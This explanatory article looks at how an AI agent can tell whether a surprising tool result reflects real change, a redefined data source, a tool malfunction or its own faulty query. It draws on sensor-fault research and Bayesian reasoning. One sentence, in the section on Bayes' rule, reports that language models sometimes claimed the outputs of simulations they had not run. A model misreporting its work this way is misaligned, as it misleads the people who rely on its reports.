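# Telling real change from tool malfunction in what an AI agent observes

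## What a surprising tool result can mean

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human oversight. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions planning, handling uncertain outcomes, and interacting with an environment, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. On its own, the model only produces text. To look up a stock level or send an email, it needs tools, which are outside software that carries out its requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples.

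Sometimes a tool returns a surprising value to an agent with no sign that anything has gone wrong. The world may have changed, the data behind the tool may have changed, or the tool may be broken. The agent has to work out which of these happened, and it often has to act before it knows.

A tool call is a request to a tool, and the tool result is what comes back. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* describes the exchange. The developer gives the model a schema for each tool, which describes what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The model writes a structured request. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then makes another call or finishes. It receives only the schema and the result, never the tool's code. In the weather example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the entire result is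 "15 degrees". The model cannot determine which weather station took the measurement, or when, unless the result includes that information.

Some failures are labeled as errors. The same Anthropic page describes an optional `is_error` field, which the developer sets to true when running the tool produces an error, for example because the weather service is down. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, has a similar flag for failed requests, invalid inputs and broken business rules. These flags only help when some software involved has already detected the problem.

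A silent error is a wrong result that is well formed and carries no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gives the example of a cache (a set of saved copies) that returns an out-of-date value of the correct type. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, describe an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool returns Store A with $450,000, but the underlying table lists that amount for Store B. Checking whether the amount is plausible would not catch the error, because only the store name is wrong. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, use a broader definition that includes incomplete results. In their example, the records a service returns may all be accurate, but they are only the first 1,000 of 10,000, and the agent passes them on as "the records".

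### The inventory example

Suppose a company stocks one product in roughly equal amounts at ten sites, and an agent does the reordering. Every morning the agent calls an inventory tool, which returns about 500 units. Today it returns 50, with no error message.

One explanation is that a large shipment left last night. In that case, the change is real and the result is correct, so the agent should act on it, which here means placing an order.

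It's also possible that somebody reorganised the company's database yesterday, and the tool now counts stock at one site instead of ten. This is a source change. The tool still works as built, and 50 is a valid count, but its meaning has changed. The agent should read both this result and tomorrow's as the stock of one site, and look for the other nine.

The tool may also have dropped a digit and returned a stock of 500 as 50. This is a malfunction because the value is wrong by the tool's own specification. The agent should discard the value, get the figure another way if it can, and report the fault.

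The agent sees the same number in all three cases, so if it chooses its response from that number alone, it will sometimes choose badly. The table lists the likely consequences.

| What happened | Agent acts on 50 | Agent reads 50 as one site's stock | Agent discards 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change: 50 units left in total | Reorders in time | Believes about 500 remain, and stock runs out | Keeps using yesterday's 500, and stock runs out |
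| Source change: 50 at one site, about 500 in total | Orders some 450 units too many | Gets the total right and asks for the other nine sites | Throws away a good figure and waits for a repair that will not come |
| Malfunction: about 500 in total, one digit lost | Orders some 450 units too many | Lands near the truth by luck, until the tool drops a different digit | Falls back on another source and reports the fault |

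Engineers who monitor physical plants have a version of this problem. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, considers sensor readings from places such as water treatment works and production lines. A reading can be unexpected because the physical process changed, the instrument is failing, or something between the instrument and the software corrupted the value. The plant's operators handle a process change, and maintenance handles a failing instrument. A corrupted data path needs repair and casts doubt on all the data from the affected period. Confusing these causes can send a technician to a working sensor or lead the operators to dismiss a real event.

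Klymenko's categories don't exactly match those of the inventory example. The digit could have been lost inside the tool or on the way to the agent, and both count as malfunction because the agent should distrust the value either way. Klymenko's list has no separate entry for source change, probably because the meaning of a thermometer reading rarely changes suddenly, whereas the meaning of a database field can change whenever someone edits a query or moves a table.

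The distinction between source change and malfunction also matters in experiments on agents. Tao and Yin alter only the result that a tool returns and leave the source tables untouched, so an agent in their tests can find the right answer by going back to the raw rows. After a source change, the agent may not be able to do this, because the raw rows themselves have changed.

### When the mistake is the agent's

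A fourth possibility is that the agent itself made a mistake, and nothing happened to the world, the data or the tool. The agent may have asked the wrong question or expected the wrong answer.

A wrong question need not produce an error message. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of one query to a commercial people-search service. Asked for people of seniority `vp` at companies in a given size range, the service returned 28,417 matches. With `vice_president` in place of `vp` it returned zero. When the researchers wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of the comma that the service expects, they got 160,884 matches, exactly as many as with no size range at all, so the service had evidently ignored that condition. All four calls came back marked as successful. Across services from 27 vendors, malformed values failed silently in 44 of 61 cases where only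 the written description stated the rule, and in none of 111 where the schema stated it in a form that software can check. (Several of the authors work for Monid, the company that supplied the access to these services, though the study also publishes its code and call records.)

Li and colleagues do not blame the model for such a query, because `vice_president` is a reasonable guess and the service did not indicate that it was wrong. Even so, the fix is to change the query. If the inventory agent wrote a new request this morning and happened to add a filter for one site, 50 is the correct answer to that request, and the agent should ask again without the filter. A faulty query is also the easiest possibility to check, as long as the harness keeps a log. If today's call matches yesterday's word for word, a badly written filter cannot explain the drop since yesterday, unless the service now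 interprets the same call differently, which would be a source change.

It is harder for an agent to notice that its own expectation is out of date. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, point out that a language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so a tool with newer information can correctly contradict it. They also attribute such conflicts to tools that return bad data and models that misuse tools. An agent's own notes go out of date too. If the inventory agent last checked two months ago and stock has been falling steadily since, the reading of 50 is correct and there was no sudden event to explain. The agent should accept the value and update its expectation.

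Singh and colleagues provide some evidence on how often the agent is at fault. They confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 biological tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Of these, 52 arose in the interfaces through which programs query the underlying databases and 25 in the wrapper code that adapts those interfaces for agents. Only a few came from an agent misreading a usable result. The researchers looked for failures where the documentation already suggested them, so these figures are not a rate for tools in general, and different test queries could well have turned up more misreadings.

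Agents can also make the opposite mistake and blame the tool for their own failure. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes an agent that failed a spreadsheet task, then reviewed a damaged record of its attempt and wrote down lessons for next time. It blamed the failure on garbled or truncated output and stored a lesson about how far to trust tool output, which would not have helped it with the next spreadsheet.

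### Locating the source of an error

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, proposed a general scheme for where wrong results come from. It has three sources:

- **Tool input.** The request itself is faulty, as with an ambiguous search query or a blurry image handed to a text-recognition program.
- **Context.** The information about the surroundings is wrong or insufficient. A household robot may plan badly because it has not yet looked inside a closed cupboard.
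- **The tool.** The request and the context are fine and the tool still gets it wrong, for instance because a search engine's database has gaps.

They attach a tolerance to each source. Write $i$ for the input, $c$ for the context, $t$ for the tool and $o$ for its output, let a star mark the ideal version of each, and let $d$ measure the distance between the actual and the ideal. Then

$$d(i,i^*)<\epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c,c^*)<\epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t,t^*)<\epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o,o^*)<\epsilon$$

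If all three are close enough to ideal, so is the output. The threshold $\epsilon$ depends on the task, since an output counts as critically wrong only when the deviation makes the final result worse. If the inventory agent reorders whenever stock falls below 100 and the true stock is 500, a tool result of 490 is wrong but harmless, while a result of 50 triggers an unnecessary order.

The agent's wrong query is an error in the tool input, and the dropped digit is an error in the tool. Source change is harder to classify. It could be a context error, since the agent doesn't know that the count now covers one site, but Sun and colleagues classify incomplete databases as tool errors. Real change fits none of the three categories, because the scheme classifies errors and a correct result isn't an error. An agent that starts by asking which component failed is therefore assuming, without having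 checked, that the result is wrong.

Sun and colleagues then separate three tasks. The first, failure detection, is recognising that a result is wrong enough to matter. The second, fault assignment, is tracing the error to the input, the context or the tool, and identifying which tool if there are several. The third, recovery planning, can involve refining (correcting the request or adding context) or replacing (improving the tool or switching to another one). Fault assignment needs to come before recovery because refining the query doesn't fix a tool that drops digits. They warn that recovery methods that assume a cause may bring no overall improvement.

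Their own experiments test only detection, and most later work on silent errors also measures whether the agent notices. Some studies measure instead, or also, whether the agent completes its task. Fault assignment gets very little attention. Kraishan compares five studies that inject faults into tools, including Kraishan's own. The comparison lists outcomes such as detection, replanning, recovery and repetition, but it doesn't list naming the source of the fault for any of the five. Recovery is a poor measure of fault assignment, because an agent that just repeats the call will recover from a one-time fault without diagnosing anything.

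### False alarms and missed faults

An agent can misjudge a tool result in two ways. It can raise a false alarm by treating a sound result as faulty, which includes refusing to believe a real change. It can also miss a fault by accepting a wrong result as sound, which includes not noticing a source change. In the inventory example, the company runs out of stock after a false alarm and pays for 450 surplus units after a missed fault, and which of these is worse depends on the product.

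Agents running on current language models sometimes miss bad tool results and sometimes report problems that don't exist. *AgentPerturb* (2026) closely examines 30 episodes in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded with clean inputs but failed after the researchers altered something. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or an answer might be wrong, and in none did it suspect that anyone had altered its inputs. The episodes were selected because the agent failed, so they provide little evidence of how often agents catch such errors. Kraishan found that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the experiment had injected no fault. Some of those reports were correct, because the test environments produce some genuine error messages.

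An agent can miss a fault when the tool's result isn't surprising. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report from a widely used code editor in which a tool succeeded but returned an old snapshot of the data. In the inventory example, the tool would still return 500 the morning after the shipment left. Because that value looks normal, the agent has no reason to stop.

An agent can also detect a problem correctly and still respond badly. Suppose the tool has begun to count only one site, and the agent decides that the tool is broken. The agent was right to doubt the number as a company-wide total, but it made a mistake in attribution, the step of deciding what caused the surprising result. This differs from a false alarm or a missed fault. The agent files a repair request for a tool that is running as built, and the tool will return about 50 again tomorrow.

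## What the readings alone can and cannot reveal

The inventory agent has a record of past readings and a sudden drop from 500 to 50. Whether a closer analysis of those numbers could identify the cause depends on how a reading comes about. Klymenko describes this in one equation:

$$y_t = D_t\big(h(x_t) + b_t + n_t\big), \qquad n_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_t^2)$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the readings, and $y_t$ is the value that reaches the software. The other terms are:

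- $x_t$, the true quantity, here the company's total stock.
- $h$, the measurement function, meaning what a working instrument reports about $x$. For the inventory tool, this is the sum over ten sites.
- $b_t$, the bias, an error that the instrument adds to every reading and that may change slowly.
- $n_t$, the noise, a random error that averages zero and has a typical size of $\sigma_t$.
- $D_t$, the data path between the instrument and the software. A healthy path passes the value on unchanged, and a broken one may lose it, repeat it or replace it with zero.

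A real change, which Klymenko calls a process change, is a change in $x$. Of the two kinds of malfunction, an instrument fault changes $b$, $\sigma$ or $h$, and data-path corruption changes $D$.

A source change, such as the switch to a one-site count, alters $h$, so Klymenko's scheme would treat it as an instrument fault. In the readings, a source change often looks like a lasting bias step, because every value from one morning on is about 450 too low. But the two respond differently to a sale. If the company then sells 20 units, spread evenly over the sites, a tool with a bias of −450 would go from 50 to 30, and so would a sound tool if only 50 units were left. The one-site count would go from 50 to 48. An agent could use this difference if it knew about the sale, but not from the readings alone.

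Physical sensors have source changes too. *Probabilistic Models for Anomaly Detection in Remote Sensor Data Streams* (Dereszynski and Dietterich, 2012) describes thermometers on towers in an Oregon forest. Snow sometimes buried the lowest thermometer, which then read about −2 °C for some three weeks. It was working correctly but measuring the temperature of snow instead of air. Technicians also sometimes swapped the cables of two thermometers during maintenance, so each working thermometer's readings were recorded under the other's name.

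### Different causes, identical readings

Klymenko proves that a single stream of readings can't separate a shift in the world from an equal shift in the instrument's bias. Assume that the data path is healthy and that $h$ simply reports $x$. Each reading is then $x_t + b_t + n_t$. Now compare two histories that diverge at some moment $t_0$. In one, the true quantity moves by an amount $a$ and the instrument stays as it was. In the other, the true quantity stays where it was and the bias moves by $a$. From $t_0$ on, the readings are

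$$(x_t + a) + b_t + n_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_t + (b_t + a) + n_t$$

These sums are equal, and the noise has the same distribution in both, so any sequence of readings is equally likely under both histories. In the inventory example, without noise, the sums are 50 + 0 and 500 − 450.

Therefore, no test on the readings alone can beat chance. A rule that answers "the world changed" in 90% of the cases where the world did change must also give that answer in 90% of the cases where the bias changed, because it receives the same inputs. Collecting more readings doesn't help, since the sums match at every later moment too, and a more capable model doesn't help either. Knowing that large shipments are more common than tool faults would help, but that knowledge comes from outside the readings.

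The proof for slow drift is the same, with the fixed amount $a$ replaced by one that grows steadily, $\beta(t - t_0)$. If stock starts at 500, the tool shows 450 after ten days whether stock falls by five units a day or stays at 500 while the tool's undercount grows by five units a day. The proof requires only that the real quantity could plausibly have changed at that rate.

*Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) reports a related difficulty, even with several sensors and a trusted model of the system. The researchers simulated ten coupled oscillators, measured five of them, and trained a neural network on fault-free data to help predict the measurements. Sudden faults produced a spike in the faulty sensor's prediction error. When the researchers introduced a fault smoothly, the predictions began to follow the faulty sensor's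 readings. The method still detected a fault, but it couldn't identify which sensor was faulty.

### What outside information adds

Klymenko gives two kinds of information that can help distinguish real change from malfunction. One is a limit on how fast the real quantity can move. If $x$ changes by at most $\rho$ between readings, then over $m$ readings it changes by at most $m\rho$, and a larger step can't be entirely real. If the company's loading dock can ship at most 200 units a night, a drop of 450 overnight points to a fault in the tool or its data. The same drop over three nights could be real, because the dock could have shipped 600.

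Noise blurs this limit, so the test needs a margin. Klymenko compares the median of five readings with the median of the five before them. A real change can shift the median by at most $5\rho$ in that time, and noise rarely shifts the comparison by more than about $2.4\sigma$. The method therefore blames the instrument when the jump exceeds

$$\frac{5\rho}{\sigma} + 2.4$$

measured in units of $\sigma$. In Klymenko's two simulated processes, a tank and a heated vessel, this comes to 3.15 and 3.40. The results follow the threshold closely. For bias steps of $2\sigma$, the method correctly blamed the instrument in 24% of cases for the tank and 12% for the vessel. At $4\sigma$ the shares were 89% and 79%, and from $5\sigma$ upwards they were at least 97.1%. When Klymenko removed the speed test, correct attribution of bias steps in the main benchmark fell from 99.1% to zero.

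A speed limit can't help with slow drift, which by definition stays below it. For that the monitor needs a second channel, meaning another source of readings that the fault doesn't affect. Klymenko's second channel measures how much the true quantity changes at each step:

$$r_t = x_t - x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the channel's own small error. Adding up these changes gives an estimate of how far the real quantity has moved since $t_0$. The monitor subtracts this estimate from the main reading. If the world moved, the two cancel and the difference stays flat. If the instrument drifted, the difference grows in proportion to the time elapsed, while the accumulated errors of the second channel grow only with its square root. Any steady drift therefore shows up eventually. With a drift of $0.05\sigma$ per reading and a second-channel error of the same size, for example, the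 gap after 100 readings is $5\sigma$ and the accumulated error is about $0.5\sigma$.

For the inventory agent, a log of goods entering and leaving the warehouses could play this role. If the log shows that 450 units left last night, the drop is real, but if it shows 20, the inventory figure has a problem.

The log helps only if whatever affected the inventory figure didn't also affect the log. If both come from the reorganised database, they may agree and both be wrong. Dereszynski and Dietterich's towers each had four thermometers at different heights, but the snow that buried the one at 1.5 metres also flattened the daily temperature swings at 2.5 metres.

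Even a fully independent second channel can show only that the world didn't change as the reading suggests. It can't distinguish a malfunction from a change in the source. To do that, the agent needs information about the tool or its data, such as a record of recent database changes or the number of sites included in the total.

### Patterns that do separate causes

Level shifts and slow trends are hard to tell apart from real changes, but many other faults leave a pattern that a real quantity would hardly ever produce. For instance, a tank's water level moves a little all the time, and the sensor adds noise, so six identical readings in a row suggest that the sensor is stuck. The table lists the main patterns that Klymenko's method checks for and the cause it assigns to each.

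| Pattern in the readings | Klymenko's test | Assigned cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible value | The value is absent or outside the declared range | Data path |
| Replay | Four readings in a row each exactly match one from the last 256 | Data path |
| Isolated spikes | One to four readings lie at least $4.5\sigma$ from the median of the last 11, and the level doesn't change | Data path |
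| Saturation | The recent maximum or minimum recurs three times within 64 readings | Instrument |
| Stuck value | Six readings in a row are identical | Instrument |
| Noise growth | The typical jump between neighbouring readings is at least 1.8 times its normal size, with little change in level | Instrument |
| Level change that is too fast | The jump exceeds the speed limit plus the noise margin | Instrument |
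| Level change at a plausible speed | The level has settled, and no second channel contradicts it | Process |
| Level that keeps moving | Still moving after 240 readings, with no second channel | Undetermined |

The noise test must not count real movement as noise. Klymenko's first version measured how widely the readings scattered around a prediction. The prediction lagged behind steady real changes, so those changes registered as instrument noise. The final version measures the jumps between neighbouring readings, which a slow change barely affects.

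Klymenko proves the impossibility results but only expects these patterns to separate the causes, and leaves the question of how well they do so to the experiments. The line between instrument faults and data-path faults is also partly a convention, because Klymenko defines both by the patterns themselves. In the forest data, the recording device wrote −6999 whenever it received a voltage outside a thermometer's range. Klymenko's method would call this data-path corruption because the value is impossible, although the trouble could be in the sensor or its wiring, a difference that matters mainly to the technician who has to find the fault.

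Spikes are harder to interpret outside a plant. A large tank can't empty and refill within a second, so a one-second spike in its level must be an error, but a share price could briefly spike because of an actual trade. *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga, 2010) lists real events and malicious attacks among the possible sources of outlying readings, alongside noise and errors.

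### How the attribution rule works

The method assigns a cause only after a window of 40 readings, which starts when the first detector responds. The detectors include the pattern tests above and standard tests for a change in level, such as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become significant. At the end of the window, the rule checks how far the level has moved, whether it is still moving, and how large the fastest jump was. It then goes through a fixed list of conditions and stops at the first one that applies. Each verdict includes the evidence behind it, so an operator can see the reason for it.

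If the level is still moving and there is no second channel, the rule postpones the verdict for up to 240 readings, then returns "undetermined". Without this delay, correct attribution of level shifts fell from 99.0% to zero, and the rule returned "undetermined" for 28.5% of all detected events.

However, the rule returns "undetermined" in only some of the cases where the proofs show that the readings can't identify the cause. If a sensor drifts for a while and then stops, its readings settle at a new level and the rule reports a process change, although the readings don't favor that explanation over sensor drift. Klymenko writes that a method that names a confident cause in such cases is guessing, and by that standard the rule sometimes guesses. Choosing "process" may still be sensible where real trends are much more common than drifting sensors, but that choice relies on prior knowledge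 about the plant.

### What the experiments found

Klymenko tested the method on the simulated tank and vessel in 100 runs of 20,000 readings each, with the settings fixed beforehand. Klymenko injected 2,942 events of 13 kinds: three kinds of real change, five of instrument fault and five of data-path fault.

The method detected 96.3% of the events. It named the correct cause for 91.2% of those using one channel, and for 99.0% with the second channel. For noise growth, stuck values, saturation and all five data-path faults, the one-channel figure was at least 99.1%.

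Sensor drift was the exception, as the proof implies. Using one channel, the method detected 207 drifts but attributed only 2 to the instrument. It called 176 a process change, 28 undetermined and 1 a data-path fault. With the second channel, it correctly attributed 198 of the 213 drifts it detected.

The 91.2% average depends heavily on how many drifts the benchmark contains. Drifts made up about 7% of the detected events but 205 of the roughly 250 whose cause the one-channel method failed to identify. In a plant where most sensor faults are slow drifts, the same method would do much worse. Its "process" verdicts are also less reliable than its overall average, since about a quarter of them were wrong when it had only one channel.

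Slow events were also hard to detect. The one-channel method missed 108 events. In 47 cases, an earlier alarm was still under review when the event began. In the other 61, no detector responded, and 55 of those events were gradual real changes or drifts.

Klymenko tested the method on real background noise by injecting 2,040 more events into recordings from a water-circulation rig with eight sensors. The method, which had no second channel here, detected 80.8% of the events and attributed 84.5% of those correctly. It raised more false alarms than in the simulations.

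Two of the reasons are relevant to agents. Some recorded signals moved faster than the speed limit Klymenko set, and the method attributed 24 of the 112 level shifts it detected to the instrument. If the speed limit is too strict, a monitor will mistake real changes for malfunctions. Also, two of the eight sensors report in coarse steps, so their readings often repeat even when nothing is wrong. The method switches off its tests for exact repeats on such channels. Across all eight, it caught 62.5% of stuck values and 63.8% of replays, compared with over 99% in the simulations.

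All of these figures come from Klymenko, who designed both the method and the benchmark. The paper acknowledges that the injected faults reflect its author's assumptions, and that using separate data for development and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The rig recording was also used in development. The rig's labelled anomalies can't resolve this problem, because the labels show when something went wrong but not why. The failure on drift is better supported than the exact percentages, because it follows from the proof and would appear in any fair test.

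### Real and apparent sensor faults

Engineers worked on these questions long before AI agents existed, partly because sensors in the field often fail. *Sensor Network Data Faults and Their Detection Using Bayesian Methods* (Ni, 2008) describes a project that measured the climate around a redwood tree and could use only 49% of its data. In another project, on Great Duck Island, researchers classified between 3% and 60% of each sensor's data as faulty.

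An obvious approach is to predict each sensor's reading from related sensors and flag any that disagree. The trouble is that one broken sensor also spoils the predictions for its neighbours. Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model for Sensor Validation*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, call the broken sensor's fault real and the neighbours' faults apparent. They use a simplified gas turbine with four sensors to show how to tell them apart:

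1. The model predicts power output from temperature and pressure, temperature from power and fuel, pressure from power, and fuel from temperature.
2. Suppose someone cuts the wires of the temperature sensor. Its reading no longer matches the prediction, so it looks faulty.
3. Power and fuel also look faulty, because their predictions rely on the bad temperature. Pressure looks fine, because its prediction uses only power.
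4. A single fault in the power sensor would instead make power, temperature and pressure look faulty. A fault in the pressure sensor would affect pressure and power, and a fault in the fuel sensor would affect fuel and temperature.
5. Only a temperature fault produces the observed combination, so the real fault lies there.

The method can't tell apart sensors that have the same neighbours, such as three temperature averages in a fuller model of the turbine. According to the paper, it works well when a sensor fails outright, but operators often face sensors that slowly lose calibration.

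The paper also describes a limitation that matters more here. If a mechanical problem slowed the turbine down, its speed would no longer fit the temperature and pressure, and the method might report a faulty speed sensor. According to the paper, recognising a fault in the process itself requires a new level of reasoning. More sensors don't prevent this false alarm, because the model describes how the readings relate in a healthy turbine, and a real breakdown can change those relations. Klymenko's second channel avoids this problem because it measures the movement of the same quantity, and the two channels must agree however the plant behaves.

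Their follow-up, *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013), which dates from the late 1990s, gives each sensor a probability of being faulty and updates it with every check. Sensor validation is the bottom layer, and the layers above diagnose the plant. The researchers tested the method on 21 temperature signals from a power plant in Mexico by replacing individual readings with wrong ones. Under one of the stricter criteria, when the wrong value was off by at least 50%, the false-alarm rate was 2.9% and the method missed 0.4% of faults. When it was off by 25%, the rates were 6.5% and 5.8%. Every fault in the test was a sensor fault, so the results don't show how often the method would mistake a real turbine problem for a sensor fault.

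Dereszynski and Dietterich combined uncertainty about the weather and the sensor in one model. Every 15 minutes, it estimates how far the temperature has departed from what is normal for the time and season, and whether the thermometer is working. They kept discovering new kinds of fault, so they gave up on describing each one and focused on modeling normal temperatures accurately. If a reading is very unlikely as weather, the model classifies the sensor as bad.

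A thermometer that had lost its sun shield shows what this approach can and cannot detect from a single stream. Direct sunlight raised its readings by about 5 °C, but only on sunny days. The model flagged the unusually fast rise in the morning and the fast fall later in the day. It sometimes accepted the peak in between, when the temperature was too high but changed at a normal rate. The swapped cables were even harder to detect, because the two thermometers usually differed by a fraction of a degree and neither stream looked odd by itself. The researchers suggest comparing all four thermometers on a tower, because the top one should be the warmest in mid-afternoon and the coolest in the middle of the night.

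Their model caught 77% of the readings that a human expert had marked as faulty, but only 38% of the readings it flagged were ones the expert had marked. The second figure is low partly because many of the test years contained very few faults, so false alarms outnumbered them even at a low rate.

Other researchers have used networks of sensors to separate events from faults. In *Distributed Bayesian Algorithms for Fault-Tolerant Event Region Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Krishnamachari and Iyengar report, based on theory and simulation, that their method could correct 85–95% of sensor faults even when 10% of the sensors were faulty.

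### Tools that agents call rarely

An agent may call a tool once a day or only once ever, far less often than a plant monitor that may receive a reading every second. Klymenko's method needs 600 readings to learn what is normal on a channel and then usually another 40 to produce a verdict. The inventory agent calls its tool once a morning, so the method would need about 20 months of preparation and then nearly six weeks to produce a verdict, long after the product had sold out.

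The impossibility results carry over in full because they don't depend on whether readings are numeric or how often they arrive. If a real change and a malfunction would produce the same text, no analysis of that text can tell which occurred.

Limits on how fast a quantity can change also carry over, but they are less useful when the agent goes a long time between calls. If a dock can ship at most 200 units a night, shipping can't explain an overnight drop of 450. But if the agent last checked a month ago, the dock could have shipped 6,000 units since then, so the limit rules out very little.

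Tests for exact repeats need more care, because a stock count is a whole number and may stay at 500 for days. Klymenko's method switches these tests off for coarse sensors, which behave similarly. A repeated timestamp is more informative. If a tool is supposed to take a new count every morning but returns yesterday's timestamp, it is probably serving an old copy.

The closest older parallel to an agent's tools is the wrapper, a program that extracts data such as prices or addresses from web pages. *Automatic Wrapper Adaptation by Tree Edit Distance Matching* (2011) points out that a small change to a page may leave the wrapper running but returning incorrect data, which is usually worse than a breakdown.

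Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011) tried to catch such failures from the form of the returned text in *Wrapper Maintenance*. Their program learned, for example, that street addresses tend to start with a number followed by a capitalised word. It also recorded statistics such as the average length of a field. From May 1999 to March 2000, the researchers sent sets of 15 to 30 queries through 27 wrappers every 7 to 10 days, and the program compared the new results with the last correct ones. They reused queries for nearly all the sources, so a badly written new query couldn't explain a difference in those results.

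The program made 438 comparisons, and the researchers identified 37 changes among them by hand. The program caught 35 of these changes and raised 13 false alarms. Checking the form of text can therefore work with weekly samples, although each check used a batch of results and an agent often has only one result.

The program could detect that something had changed but didn't identify the cause. The 37 changes included redesigned websites and seven changes inside the wrappers. One false alarm came from a real change in the world. Most stock prices had fallen on the day the program learned the normal pattern and risen on the day of the test, so the column of price changes looked wrong. Another came from an online factbook that had begun to write "sq km" instead of "km2", which changed the text but not the facts.

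Checks of this kind also accept a wrong value in the right form. An incorrect street address still starts with a number and a capitalised word, and "Store A" has the same form as "Store B". If the inventory tool returns only "50", the agent cannot tell from the form that the source has changed. A result like "50 units, 1 site, counted at 06:00" would point the agent to the change at once, provided the tool fills in the extra fields correctly.

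## How evidence shifts belief between the causes

The inventory agent can't tell from its readings alone why the tool returned 50. But it may know that large shipments happen more often than tool faults, and that some causes are more likely than others to produce a reading of 50. Bayes' rule combines these facts into a probability for each cause.

### Bayes' rule in the inventory example

The rule needs two numbers for each cause. The prior is the chance that the cause occurs on a given morning, estimated before the agent looks at the result. The likelihood is the chance of reading 50 if that cause has occurred. Multiplying the two gives each cause a weight. Its share of the total weight is the posterior, meaning its probability once the agent has seen the reading:

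$$P(C_i \mid 50) = \frac{P(50 \mid C_i)\,P(C_i)}{\sum_j P(50 \mid C_j)\,P(C_j)}$$

The priors and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of reading 50 | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 2% | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 30.8% |
| Source change | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 30.8% |
| Malfunction | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 38.5% |

The example assumes that the tool never returns 50 on the other 97.3% of mornings, when nothing unusual happens. The likelihood of a 50 after a real change is low because a large shipment could leave almost any number of units behind. It is higher after a source change because there are only a few obvious ways to redefine a stock count, such as counting one site instead of ten.

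Before the reading, a real change was four times as likely as a malfunction. But a malfunction is five times as likely to produce a reading of 50, so it is now slightly more likely than a real change, by 5 to 4. If the agent named the most probable cause, it would be wrong more than 60% of the time. When the odds are this close, the agent's best choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

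Outside information changes the likelihoods. If the loading dock's limit of 200 units a night applies, the weight of a real change falls to zero, and the posteriors become 44.4% for a source change and 55.6% for a malfunction.

Language models can do this arithmetic if they have all the numbers and can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify which of eight classes a fictional protein belonged to as experimental results came in. The prompt contained the prior and the exact probabilities linking each class to the results. Without reasoning, the newer models often picked the most probable class but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their answers were almost exact, and the remaining errors were mostly calculation slips. In a harder version that required a simulation, models sometimes reported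 the output of simulations they hadn't run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on this version once it could run Python.

An agent rarely has these numbers in its prompt. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) replaces the true likelihoods with a language model's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how typical an observation would look under each hypothesis.

### Where the priors could come from

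The next table keeps the likelihoods of the example and changes one prior at a time. These figures are also invented.

| Situation | Real change | Source change | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30.8% | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| Large stock movements on 10% of mornings | 69.0% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Database work under way, source change at 2% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 10.2% |
| Unreliable tool, malfunction at 5% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 86.2% |

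A reading of 50 suggests a different cause in each of the last three rows, so an agent with poor priors will often reach the wrong conclusion even if its arithmetic is correct.

The prior for a real change is usually the easiest to estimate, because the company has records. If stock moved sharply on 7 of the last 365 mornings, the prior is about 2%.

The agent could estimate the prior probability of a malfunction from a log of past calls, but only if somebody later checked the results, since a silent error looks like any other entry. Finding no faults in the checked calls doesn't justify a prior of zero. A common correction, Laplace smoothing, adds one imaginary fault and one imaginary sound result to the count, so 200 checked calls without a fault give a prior of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

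*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a record of this kind for agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. It covers each tool configuration and type of task separately, because a tool may do well on one task and badly on another. A tool with a poor record gets stricter checks, but even one with a good record has to supply evidence for its current result. The researchers also compared the tool results in 1,229 recorded runs with reference answers. Across three benchmarks, 22.7% to 41.3% of the tasks that relied on tool results contained at least one wrong result with no error message. That is far above the example's 0.5%, but a task may involve many calls, and recognising objects in an image is harder than looking up a number.

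Source changes are the hardest to estimate, because the people who make them may not tell the agent. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same test requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses, although the researchers had fixed the software versions. That averages about 0.15% per tool per day, close to the 0.2% in the example. The count includes changes from any cause, so some could be malfunctions.

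An average also hides large differences between tools. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official Model Context Protocol registry for 89 days. Among those with enough observations, three-quarters never changed their registry entry, while the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Because the same servers changed repeatedly, only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, compared with the 35.8% predicted by compounding the typical daily rate. Servers that had changed their description before had a 13.8% chance of doing so in the next period, compared with 2.8% for the rest. These figures describe registry entries, not what the tools return, but they suggest that an agent should start from the particular tool's history when that history is available.

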